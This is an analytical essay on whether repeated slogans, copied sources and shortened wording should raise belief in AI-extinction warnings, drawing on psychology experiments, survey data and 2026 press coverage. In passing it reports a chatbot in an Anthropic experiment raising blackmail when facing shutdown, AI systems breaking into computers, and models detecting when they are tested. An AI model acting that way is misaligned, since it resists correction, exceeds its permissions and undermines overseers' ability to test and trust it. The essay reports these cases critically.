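How much a listener should learn from hearing a claim again depends on how often people repeat true claims of that kind compared with false ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer most simply in odds, where 3 to 1 means that the claim is three times as likely to be true as false:

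odds after hearing it again = odds before × (rate at which people repeat true claims ÷ rate at which they repeat false ones)

The fraction in brackets is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener starts out thinking the claim is 50 per cent likely to be true, or odds of 1 to 1. If people repeat true claims three times as often as false ones, hearing the claim again raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If a campaign would repeat its claim equally often whether it was true or false, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 50 per cent, however often they hear it.

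Few campaigns would keep repeating a claim regardless of what they learned about it. Suppose the probability that a campaign keeps repeating a claim is 95 per cent if the claim is true and 90 per cent if it is false, because someone might discover the error and persuade the others to drop it. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, which raises a listener's confidence in the claim from 50 to 51 per cent. The listener can't multiply by 1.06 again for every placard, since all the placards depend on the same decision to keep the claim.

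PauseAI's rule against spreading unverified information should raise this ratio for claims that volunteers can check, such as what a particular model did in a test. The effect is much smaller for a forecast about superintelligence, because volunteers have no comparable way to find out that the forecast is false.

In the usual laboratory experiment, half of the repeated statements are true and so are half of the new ones. The ratio is therefore exactly 1, and repetition shouldn't change anyone's rating. But as Reber and Unkelbach pointed out, experimenters create this situation by removing any link between repetition and truth. The experiments show that people trust familiarity even when it is useless, but it may still be useful in ordinary life.

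### Three witnesses, or one witness three times

The same arithmetic applies to sources if they reached the claim independently. Suppose three people each assert a claim, and each is three times as likely to do so if it is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, their statements together raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1. But if the second and third people only repeat what the first one said, they would do so whether or not it was true. Each of their statements then multiplies the odds by 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 1.

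Partial copying gives a result in between. Suppose people who judge for themselves assert the claim 60 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false, which is again a ratio of 3. The second and third people each have an even chance of copying the first, and otherwise judge for themselves. Once the first person has asserted the claim, the second asserts it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if it is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The second person's statement therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33, and so does the third person's.

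| How three people came to say the same thing | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each judged separately | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Two had an even chance of copying the first | 5.3 to 1 | 84% |
| Two copied the first | 3 to 1 | 75% |

Repetition can be stronger evidence for a claim if the person repeating it checked it first or would have refused to pass on a weak one, but a listener usually can't tell whether either is true.

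### Whether people notice copying

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, tested whether an opinion seems more widely held when one person repeats it. In their first experiment, 177 students read comments in favour of preserving open land, supposedly from a focus group of New Jersey homeowners, and estimated what share of the state's homeowners agreed. The average estimate was 57 per cent after one comment, 66 per cent after three comments by the same person and 72 per cent after one comment each from three people.

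Weaver and colleagues report that, across their studies, one person's repetition had on average 90 per cent of the influence of three people. That figure seems to compare the whole estimates, such as 66 per cent after one person's repetition and 72 per cent after three people's comments. But the estimate was already 57 per cent after a single comment, so repetition raised it by about three fifths as much as three people did, which is still far too much when the person only said the same thing again.

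Even obvious copies had some effect. In another experiment, one e-mail from a member of an invented Belgian party appeared three times on the page, as if the software had duplicated it. Participants' estimates of support within the party rose from 38 to 44 per cent, and the result held among the large majority who knew they had read identical copies from one person.

Repetition made no reliable difference when the comments favoured a more moderate position on abortion and came from a Republican, presumably because the students already knew where the Republican Party stood. But such knowledge may not protect people for long. Students at Princeton initially ignored one student's repeated calls for professional schools, which they knew were unpopular on campus. Among those who spent about five minutes on an unrelated article before estimating support, students who had read three calls from that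 student gave higher estimates than students who had read one.

These experiments measured how popular an opinion seemed, which can differ from how true it seems. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) measured belief in the claim itself. In their first experiment, 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read one article that predicted growth and one that predicted the opposite. The other two groups read four articles that predicted growth and one that did not. The four articles cited four different experts for one of these groups and the same expert for the other. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

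The table shows the increase in agreement, in points, compared with people who read only one article on each side. The later experiments used the same design with some changes.

| Experiment | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| Japan again, with participants asked to recall the sources first | 14 | 11 |
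| Japan again, only those who had said separate sources were more believable | 20 | 14 |
| Articles on a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

In the first three rows, one source cited four times was almost as convincing as four separate sources. The fourth row is less clear. Half of the participants in that experiment had said beforehand that separate sources were more believable, but the six-point gap in their ratings was not statistically reliable. The comparison involved only about 80 people, too few to rule out that they gave a repeated source moderately less weight.

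People did discount copies heavily when the claim was that a bear had appeared on a school campus. It is easy to see that if only one student saw the bear, three more articles about that student add no evidence. An economic forecast is harder to judge. A reader might suppose that four journalists chose the same economist because she was the best one to ask, in which case the repeated citation is some evidence of her expertise. Yousif and colleagues used student essays in the second experiment to make this inference less plausible, though students may also pick the source they find most convincing. Warnings about superintelligence are more like the economic forecast than the bear sighting, since nobody has seen the events they describe.

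Four citations are few by social media standards. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed people up to ten posts in favour of genetically modified crops, and asked for their confidence at the start and after every three further posts. Confidence rose after the first three whether the posts cited different experts or the same one. It then kept rising among people who saw new experts, but stayed level among those who saw the same expert again. A second experiment with posts against the crops had the same result.

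This is encouraging, but the analysis left out people who failed a memory check on the experts' names, and a passer-by might well fail it. Connor Desai and colleagues also describe a study by Alister and others in which only 23 per cent of participants consistently preferred independent experts. So people can notice copying, particularly when there is a lot of it and they can see the experts' names, but many people miss it.

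Campaigners can make copying harder to notice by changing the words. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT paraphrase posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about Covid-19. They then showed 1,200 people either identical copies, the paraphrases or unrelated posts. Compared with unrelated posts, paraphrases raised estimates of how many people agreed with the campaign's broad claim by 1.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2), and identical copies raised them by 1.2 points (−0.3 to 2.7).

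The difference between paraphrased and copied posts was only half a point and could easily be chance, even though only the paraphrases had a statistically reliable effect. Neither kind of post reliably increased belief in the claims overall, perhaps because most participants already thought them false. In an analysis that Dash and colleagues had not planned in advance, paraphrases increased belief in the exact claims more among Republicans than among Democrats. The clearest advantage of paraphrasing was that software for detecting AI-written text mostly failed to recognise the paraphrases. These came from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

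### Availability cascades

In these experiments somebody arranged the copying. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how it can also happen without a plan. People often judge how likely a danger is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. When a striking event gets people talking about a danger, examples come to mind more easily, so the danger seems more plausible and more people talk about it. Kuran and Sunstein called this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade.

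Some people join in because they have little information of their own and take other people's apparent beliefs as a guide. Others go along with what seems to be the general view because they want approval or fear criticism, whatever they privately think.

It can be rational to agree with a claim because other people have endorsed it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people speak in turn, starting from even odds, and each has a private piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 3 if it favours the claim and divides them by 3 if it doesn't. The first two have favourable evidence and say the claim is true. The third has unfavourable evidence but infers from the earlier statements that the odds were 9 to 1. Dividing by 3 leaves odds of 3 to 1 in favour, so the third person agrees too. Everyone who speaks afterwards will likewise agree, whatever their own evidence. An audience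 might hear a hundred people endorse the claim but get evidence from only the first two.

Kuran and Sunstein called activists who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs", and found them in business and government as well as in campaign groups. Environmental groups publicised the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State to support tighter regulation, while companies publicised huge damages awards to support limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein thought that cascades had sometimes produced wasteful laws and mass anxiety about minor risks, but that such campaigns often did good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Their examples of cascades included the struggle for black civil rights. Describing the spread of AI warnings as a cascade would therefore help explain how people came to believe them, but would not show whether they are true.

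### Which AI warnings are independent

The marchers' rhyme about everyone dying restates the title of one book, so the marchers who chant it are not independent witnesses to the danger, even if some of them thought of the rhyme separately. The crowd is still good evidence that many people are worried.

Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of extinction is more than 10 per cent also spread by copying. A reader who sees the figure in five newspapers can be very sure that Hubinger gave it, but has little more evidence about extinction than someone who read only the first.

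Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic added good evidence that the warning was sincere, because people seldom give up a job over a danger they don't believe in, though sincere people can be wrong. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and may have relied on much of the same evidence, so a listener shouldn't treat them as fully independent. Even so, a warning from a new insider should count for more than another placard. If the public became more worried in September because people inside the industry had spoken up, as PauseAI's British director believed, it was responding to evidence roughly in line with the formula.

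Surveys probably come closest to independent judgments, because respondents answer separately. The estimates PauseAI quotes from AI safety researchers range from 2 to 97 per cent, and people copying a number would not differ so much. The researchers may still have read the same books and accepted the same main argument. If they all missed a flaw in that argument, the flaw affects every answer based on it. A hundred such answers are stronger evidence than one, but much weaker than a hundred independent answers.

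Someone could trace these connections, as Harvey and colleagues did for blogs that denied climate change. They found that about 80 per cent of the 45 blogs they studied relied on one writer, who had done no original research on the subject. A similar count for AI risk could show how many articles, videos and speeches lead back to the same few books and researchers. Reassuring claims about AI would be worth counting too, since people can copy them just as easily.

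### Funded AI-risk influencers

AI safety groups pay for some of the recent repetition. In April 2026, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that these groups were recruiting people with large YouTube and TikTok audiences. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen of them for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of their content in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 media projects and said on its application form that it planned to spend $100,000 a month.

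ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. Andrea Miotti, who runs the group, said there was a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that creators were a major way to reach people. That is a good reason to pay for attention, but if a group would pay to spread a message whether or not it was true, the extra views don't add evidence for it.

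Competition for viewers can have a similar effect without a sponsor. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described a video he made about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown had raised the possibility of blackmail. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The experiment had not changed, so its sudden prominence was not new evidence of how dangerous the chatbot was.

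The Philadelphia Inquirer article does not show that the funders dictated anyone's conclusions. The fellowship's condition was about subject matter, which could include automation at work, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, said she mainly covered jobs. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded a research group, told the fellows the field had plenty of research and now needed people to explain it. The article also does not report that creators hid their payments, which would matter more in judging whether the practice is manipulative.

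The funding also raises doubts about whether campaigners are independent of AI companies. Political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI accuse AI safety campaigners of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, some of whose early investors also gave money to the safety movement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company, denied that campaigners were raising the alarm to help AI companies, but thought many risked being "too cozy" with those companies. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute pointed to the variety of people who had endorsed a declaration on AI policy, from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders. Such different people are unlikely to have copied one another's politics, so their agreement is more informative. But the declaration concerned matters such as human control and corporate accountability, and many of its supporters do not share the fear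 of extinction.

Hank Green, one of the best-known science presenters on YouTube, made a paid episode with ControlAI that got 1.8 million views. He told the newspaper that he wanted viewers to hear various opinions about AI, and that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers would have been wrong to take the episode as a sign that Green had examined the danger and come to share ControlAI's view.

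## What a slogan's wording adds and leaves out

Most experiments on repetition keep the wording of a statement fixed and vary how often people see it. Campaigners also choose the wording, and some wordings are more convincing than others even on a first hearing. A slogan that shortens someone's claim can also assert something that person never said.

### Rhymes and questions

The marchers' chant "Anyone builds it we all die, it is time to pause AI" rhymes, which gives it an advantage over the book title it comes from. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)* (2000), the psychologists Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh tested whether rhyme makes a claim more believable. They rewrote obscure rhyming sayings to keep the meaning but lose the rhyme, so that "woes unite foes" became "woes unite enemies". Students rated the rhyming versions as more accurate descriptions of human behaviour.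 When asked, none of them thought that rhyming sayings were more accurate in general. The difference in ratings shrank when the researchers told students to separate what a saying claimed from how well it was phrased.

Processing fluency could explain the effect of rhyme, since rhymes are easy to take in, but people may also enjoy rhymes and judge them more favorably for that reason. Old sayings are easy to accept because they are vague, nobody has much at stake in them, and almost any of them is true of somebody. Most people would want more than a rhyme before accepting a claim as serious as that AI will kill everyone.

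In a later study closer to campaigning, *Rhyme as reason in commercial and social advertising*, Petra Filkuková and Sven Hroar Klempe (2013) wrote new slogans with and without rhymes. When separate groups rated the two versions of commercial slogans, the rhyming versions scored higher for persuasiveness and trustworthiness. Slogans for social causes did well in both versions, and rhyme gave them a clear advantage only when the same people compared the two side by side. A bystander at a march hears only the rhyming version, so this experiment gives little reason to think that the rhyme itself persuades them. Rhyme may still help a chant spread, because marchers choose between chants and prefer one that is fun to shout.

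Phrasing a claim as a question may weaken the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier study in which repetition did not reliably increase belief in headlines written as questions. A question asserts nothing, and it may prompt readers to consider the answer and rely less on familiarity. But this is one study, and not finding a reliable effect doesn't show that there was none. Headline writers also tend to answer their own questions. Zeteo's headline *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) continues with nine experts warning that AI "Could Kill Us All Very Soon".

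### What repetition can do for a demand

"Pause AI" is a command, so repetition can't make it seem truer, but it can make people like it more. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, even if they learn nothing about them, and called this the mere exposure effect. He and Donald Rajecki then tested it outside the laboratory by printing unfamiliar Turkish-looking words, without explanation, in the student newspapers of two Michigan universities. Some words appeared once and others up to 25 times, and the words that were common on one campus were rare on the other. Students at both universities tended to think the words they had seen most often meant something good.

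Those students had no opinion of the words beforehand, whereas many people already have an opinion about halting AI. Montoya and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments in 2017 and found that liking rises over the first exposures and eventually falls. A chant could therefore become more appealing to people who hear it in a few news reports, but less appealing to those who hear it from a loudspeaker all afternoon. Even when repetition makes people like a slogan, they may not support the policy, just as people can enjoy an advertising jingle without buying the product.

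A demand can also contain an unstated claim. "Stop the race to extinction" presupposes that there is a race and that it leads to extinction. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition, and they usually test for one by negating the sentence and checking whether the assumption remains. Someone who answers "No, don't stop the race to extinction" has rejected the demand but accepted both assumptions. To reject the assumptions, the listener has to object to the demand's wording, which takes more effort than saying no.

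An experiment on eyewitnesses suggests that such assumptions can influence people. Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni (1975) showed students a film of a car accident, then asked some whether they had seen "a" broken headlight and others whether they had seen "the" broken headlight. Students who heard "the" were more likely to report seeing things that were not in the film. However, the students were recalling a film they had just watched, while a passer-by who reads a slogan has no memory of AI causing extinction that the wording could distort.

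Nearly all experiments on the illusory truth effect use plain statements, so it is unclear how much repetition increases belief in a presupposed claim. The effect might be larger than for a stated claim because fewer listeners question the claim, or smaller because fewer notice it. "Pause AI" presupposes only that AI development is under way and that somebody could halt it. Few people dispute that both are true now, whatever they think about the danger.

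### From a thesis to a book title

In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the "most likely result" of building a superhuman AI under anything like current circumstances was that it would kill everyone. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later put the claim on the cover of a book, which came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. The book drops "most likely". In the introduction, they write that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and relying on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

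Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies cannot choose exactly what modern AI systems will end up pursuing, because they train the systems rather than design them part by part. They expect a superintelligence to have aims its makers did not intend, to find uses it prefers for the resources people need to live, and to win any conflict over those resources. The thesis needs its conditions because the argument would fail at its first step if builders understood how to give an AI the aims they wanted.

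The title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves out:

- what "it" is;
- the condition about techniques;
- the condition about understanding;
- the reasons for expecting everyone to die.

Leaving out the reasons is harmless, since readers don't expect them in a title. Leaving "it" undefined causes more trouble. Someone who sees only the title on a placard may take "it" to mean AI in general, and would then have good reason to think the title is false, because companies have built many AI systems and people are still alive.

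The two missing conditions change the claim, because the title could be false even if the thesis is true. Suppose governments halt AI development for fifty years, researchers learn how to control a superintelligence, and someone then builds one safely. The title would be false, but the thesis could still be true. Read literally, the title supports a permanent ban, while the thesis supports a ban until people know much more.

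Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the difference between the title and the full thesis matters little in practice today. Nobody has better techniques, so anyone who built a superintelligence soon would meet the thesis's conditions, and a reader who acted on either version would oppose the same projects. That seems right for the next few years. The difference would become important if companies began to claim that they had solved the problem, because a public that knew only the title would not know what evidence to ask for.

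Their own, simpler defence of the title is that they believe it, and they write in the introduction that they are not exaggerating for effect. Soares also argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people worried about AI should say so plainly instead of softening their views to sound respectable. On this view, a hedged title would have been misleading because it would have hidden the writers' confidence.

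This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, but their critics, including some who take the danger very seriously, mostly object to the confidence itself. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, praised much of the book as an explanation of the risk for general readers but did not accept that it had established the claim in its title. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that Yudkowsky and Soares move too quickly from imperfect control of an AI's aims to catastrophe. He argued that an AI with slightly wrong aims might not have any goal that requires killing people, and that developers may be able to learn from mistakes in weaker systems before they build dangerous ones.

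Yudkowsky and Soares respond to doubts of this kind by arguing that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. Likewise, they argue, we can know that a superintelligence would defeat humanity without knowing how. The comparison is persuasive about who would win a conflict but less so about whether there would be one, because the two sides in a chess game are opponents from the start. People also have long experience of chess programs beating amateurs and none of superintelligence.

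The full thesis is just as certain as the title (everyone "will" die), so the shortening did not cause this dispute. A critic who puts the risk at 20 per cent would reject both. The title does spread that certainty to people who have never encountered the conditions or the argument. The chant goes a little further by dropping the "if", although "anyone builds it we all die" still sounds conditional to most English speakers.

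### "Half of AI researchers"

Surveys give campaigners a different kind of slogan. One popular version is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction. Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin used it in a *New York Times* opinion piece in March 2023, asking readers to imagine boarding a plane after half of its engineers had given it a 10 per cent chance of crashing. PauseAI later made a similar comparison using the average estimate of 14 per cent instead.

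Both figures go back to a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in the summer of 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some of them partial, a response rate of 17 per cent. The survey had three questions about very bad outcomes:

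| What the question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% |
| The chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcomes | 10% |

High-level machine intelligence meant machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The first question included an instruction to assume that such machines would exist at some point.

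The slogan fits the third question best. A median of 10 per cent means at least half of the respondents answered 10 per cent or more, so that part of the slogan is arithmetically correct. But only a random subset of respondents saw this question, and 162 answered it. Harari and his co-writers introduced the figure by mentioning more than 700 researchers, roughly the number who took any part of the survey. With 162 answers, the share who chose 10 per cent or more has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points.

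The third question asked about extinction through loss of control, which can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route because it is one of those routes. Yet its median answer was twice as high. AI Impacts suggested that the difference could be chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that the more specific story may have seemed more likely because it was easier to picture. Either way, campaigners who quote only the third question's result have chosen the highest of three figures.

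Of those who answered the broadest question, 48 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. A slogan about "nearly half of the researchers who replied" would therefore be accurate if it replaced "extinction" with "an outcome as bad as extinction". On the same question, 25 per cent of respondents put the chance at zero. A company could use that figure for aslogan that a quarter of AI researchers see no risk at all, which would be equally accurate and incomplete.

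Dropping "disempowerment" changes the claim considerably. If machines permanently ran everything while billions of people lived comfortably, many respondents would call that severe disempowerment, but nobody would call it extinction. The survey can't show how much of any respondent's 10 per cent referred to each outcome.

AI Impacts repeated the survey on a larger scale in 2023. It wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six venues, and 2,778, or 15 per cent, replied. Everyone who reached the extinction questions saw one of three versions, including a new one about the next hundred years. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, reports in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* that the median was 10 per cent for one version and 5 per cent for the others. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from about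 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the wording. "Half" is therefore the top of the range, and "between a third and a half" would be fairer and nearly as short.

Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95 per cent of the people who answered any question reached the last page, so few can have quit in annoyance at the mention of extinction. She also found the same median, 5 per cent, among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote their views on the subject.

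This is strong evidence that activists didn't produce the 5 per cent median. It gives less support to the slogan, which depends on the 10 per cent figure, and it doesn't show what the 85 per cent who never replied think. Grace describes the answers as rough guesses. She thinks they are mainly useful for refuting the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. A 5 per cent figure refutes that claim as well as a 10 per cent figure would.

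There is little newer evidence. A survey by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 was about 50 per cent larger than the 2023 one, but only 4 per cent of those invited responded, according to Grace. Her team ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results when she wrote. Campaigners who quote "half of AI researchers" today are therefore usually describing opinions from 2022 or 2023, before AI systems could do much of what they do now. Researchers may have become more or less worried since then.

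### Ten per cent by the end of the decade

The warnings of September 2026 became a slogan within days, and the record of who said what is unusually complete. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces posts on X by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and by Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked there. Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Marks leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems.

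| Who | Chance of extinction | Period | Whose belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | No number | "by the end of the decade" | "The people building AI" |
| Hubinger | More than 10 per cent | "within the next decade" | His own |
| Marks | No number | "in the next few years" | AI developers |

Coxon was reporting what other people believed could happen. Hubinger confirmed this and added a number he described as personal. His ten years would end in September 2036, while "the end of the decade" is 2029 or 2030, depending on how you count.

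Newspapers soon combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. Foot wrote of warnings that humanity had a 10 per cent chance of dying out before the decade ended. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, was less careful and credited the number to Coxon, although the summary beneath it correctly credits Hubinger. Other newspapers instead gave Coxon the end date that follows from Hubinger's forecast, as in Leong (2026), *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*. That headline also described Coxon as a safety researcher, but Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

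The layout of the posts probably encouraged the mistake. Hubinger replied by quoting Coxon, so readers saw "by the end of the decade" and ">10% within the next decade" in the same box. By the time Zeteo copied the posts, Hubinger's had 40.2 million views and Coxon's had 24.1 million. An editor might also shorten "within the next decade" to "within the decade", which can mean either period. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) uses the shorter phrase in the line under the headline and the full one in the first paragraph.

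The difference matters because it more than doubles the near-term risk, if the danger is the same every year. A 10 per cent chance over ten years then leaves this much for the 4.3 years to the end of 2030:

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 per cent

Conversely, a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22 per cent over the full ten years. Hubinger did not make the combined claim, though it could match his opinion, since he said "more than" 10 per cent and may think that most of the danger comes early. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* was among the few reports to point out that his forecast covered a longer period than Coxon's warning.

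Several outlets left out the time period. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) keeps "more than" but gives no date. A chance of extinction means little without a time period, since a 10 per cent risk over a year is very different from the same risk over a century. This headline is still safer than one with the wrong date, because a more than 10 per cent chance within ten years implies at least that chance over any longer time. A reader who takes the headline to mean "ever" learns a claim that is weaker than Hubinger's but follows from it.

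The same headline, like many others, combines "could" with a probability. Hubinger wrote that AI "could" kill all humans, and in the next sentence put the chance at more than 10 per cent. The headline turns this into a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone, which literally means a chance of a possibility. Almost nobody will read it that way, and the change is as harmless as Fortune (2026) changing ">10%" to "greater than 10 percent".

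Changing who made the claim is more serious. In a television interview carried by TPT, a public broadcaster in Minnesota, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar paraphrased Hubinger as saying that "we think" the chance of extinction is more than 10 per cent. Hubinger had used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone but "I personally" for the number, so the paraphrase made one scientist's estimate sound like a company position. IBTimes UK likewise used the plural "Scientists' Warning" in its headline about the Downing Street protest, though other scientists had given similar figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, said on the BBC that week that 10 per cent was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo. But Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who shared much of the alarm, wrote that he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction.

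Campaigners were in some respects more careful than the press. When Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI's British branch, described Coxon's warning to Foot, he attributed the belief to AI researchers, kept the word "could" and added no number. Miller thought 10 per cent was too low an estimate if there was no pause, but he considered extinction unlikely because he expected people to recognise the danger and stop. People who read only the headlines would probably not know that he held this view.

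The short versions also omitted the supposed source of the danger. According to the British radio station Gaydio, Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about AI being used to build a smarter version of itself. Without that detail, someone who uses a chatbot at work could think the warning is about the chatbot. They might then be alarmed about the wrong thing, or dismiss the warning because the chatbot seems harmless. A campaign could include the missing point by adding the four words "not today's AI, tomorrow's".

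Nobody calculated the 10 per cent from data. Hubinger and Coxon gave reasons to worry, but those reasons don't lead to any particular number. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes a BBC report that Hubinger did not explain how AI might wipe people out. His stated reasons were that self-improvement was arriving faster than expected and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon cited the pressure on companies to cut corners in a race, recent incidents in which AI systems had broken into computers, and models that can detect when someone is testing them. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it would.

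Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, said that people who give such figures are "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the remark and adds that "doom" means extinction to some experts and the collapse of civilisation or loss of human control to others. The estimates that newspapers list side by side therefore often refer to different outcomes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies.

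Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that people inside AI companies can use "10 per cent" as shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, while the public hears a safety alarm. The article illustrates the public's reaction with another aircraft analogy, in which the manufacturer's head of safety expects a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Aircraft engineers can base such a figure on test results and past crashes, but AI researchers have nothing comparable, so the analogy makes the AI estimate seem more precise than it is. The analogy is still reasonable for deciding whether to board, because passengers who learned that the engineers were guessing, and had no better method, would have little reason to feel safer.

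## Whether the effect carries over to AI risk campaigns

Someone who hears an AI slogan usually has an opinion about AI already and can see that the speaker wants something. Neither is usually true of people who rate trivia in a laboratory. Researchers have studied these differences one at a time, mostly with topics other than AI. Some results suggest that repetition would still make a slogan more believable to a campaign's audience, and others that it could backfire.

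### Claims that people already reject

The closest test concerned climate change. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) asked whether repetition can make a claim seem truer to people whose views contradict it. They recruited Americans online and asked for their views on climate science. Participants then read a series of "trivia statements" for eight seconds each. Some were typical of climate scientists, some of climate sceptics, and the rest were about the weather. After 15 minutes of other tasks, participants rated repeated and new claims from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

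At least 90 per cent of participants accepted that people are changing the climate. The main analysis covered only these supporters of climate science, 47 in the first experiment and 110 in the second.

| Claims | New | Read once before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' claims, first experiment | 3.57 | 4.32 | 0.75 |
| Sceptics' claims, first experiment | 2.88 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Scientists' claims, second experiment | 3.70 | 4.56 | 0.86 |
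| Sceptics' claims, second experiment | 3.18 | 3.78 | 0.60 |

Having read a sceptics' claim once before raised its truth rating by about half a point. In the second experiment, this moved the average rating from slightly false to slightly true, about the same as for scientists' claims that participants had not read before. Even the 36 people whom a standard questionnaire classed as "Alarmed" about the climate rated repeated sceptical claims as truer than new ones (3.50 versus 2.97).

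The experiments were small, which limits the evidence they provide. In the second, each person rated only two repeated and two new sceptical claims. Jiang and colleagues also excluded 47 of 99 people from the first experiment and 77 of 197 from the second, for looking up answers or failing a check meant to catch automated responses. Half of the sceptical claims in the first experiment were true, so rating them as more truthful was not always a mistake.

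The results also leave open whether prior opinion makes a difference. In both experiments, the scientists' claims gained about a quarter of a point more than the sceptics' claims. The difference was not statistically reliable, but samples of this size could easily be too small to detect moderate resistance.

If the effect carries over to AI, repetition could make warnings a little more believable to people who dismiss talk of extinction, and reassurances a little more believable to people who march over AI risk. But the participants read anonymous claims from both sides, mixed together and described as trivia. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people might resist more if they saw the opposing claims in a block or in more extreme wording. A protest presents one side's claims in a block, and wording such as "Everyone Dies" is extreme.

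### When the audience sees a persuader

In the experiment with the newspaper interview about microcredit, Koch and Zerback attributed the backfire to reactance, the resistance people feel when somebody seems to be pushing them towards a conclusion. Readers who suspected persuasion trusted the source less, so they believed the repeated sentence less.

A chanting crowd is openly trying to persuade people, so bystanders may be suspicious from the start, whereas the newspaper readers became suspicious only gradually. But bystanders also expect protesters to repeat themselves, so hearing a chant seven times seems less odd to them than noticing the same sentence seven times in an interview does to a reader.

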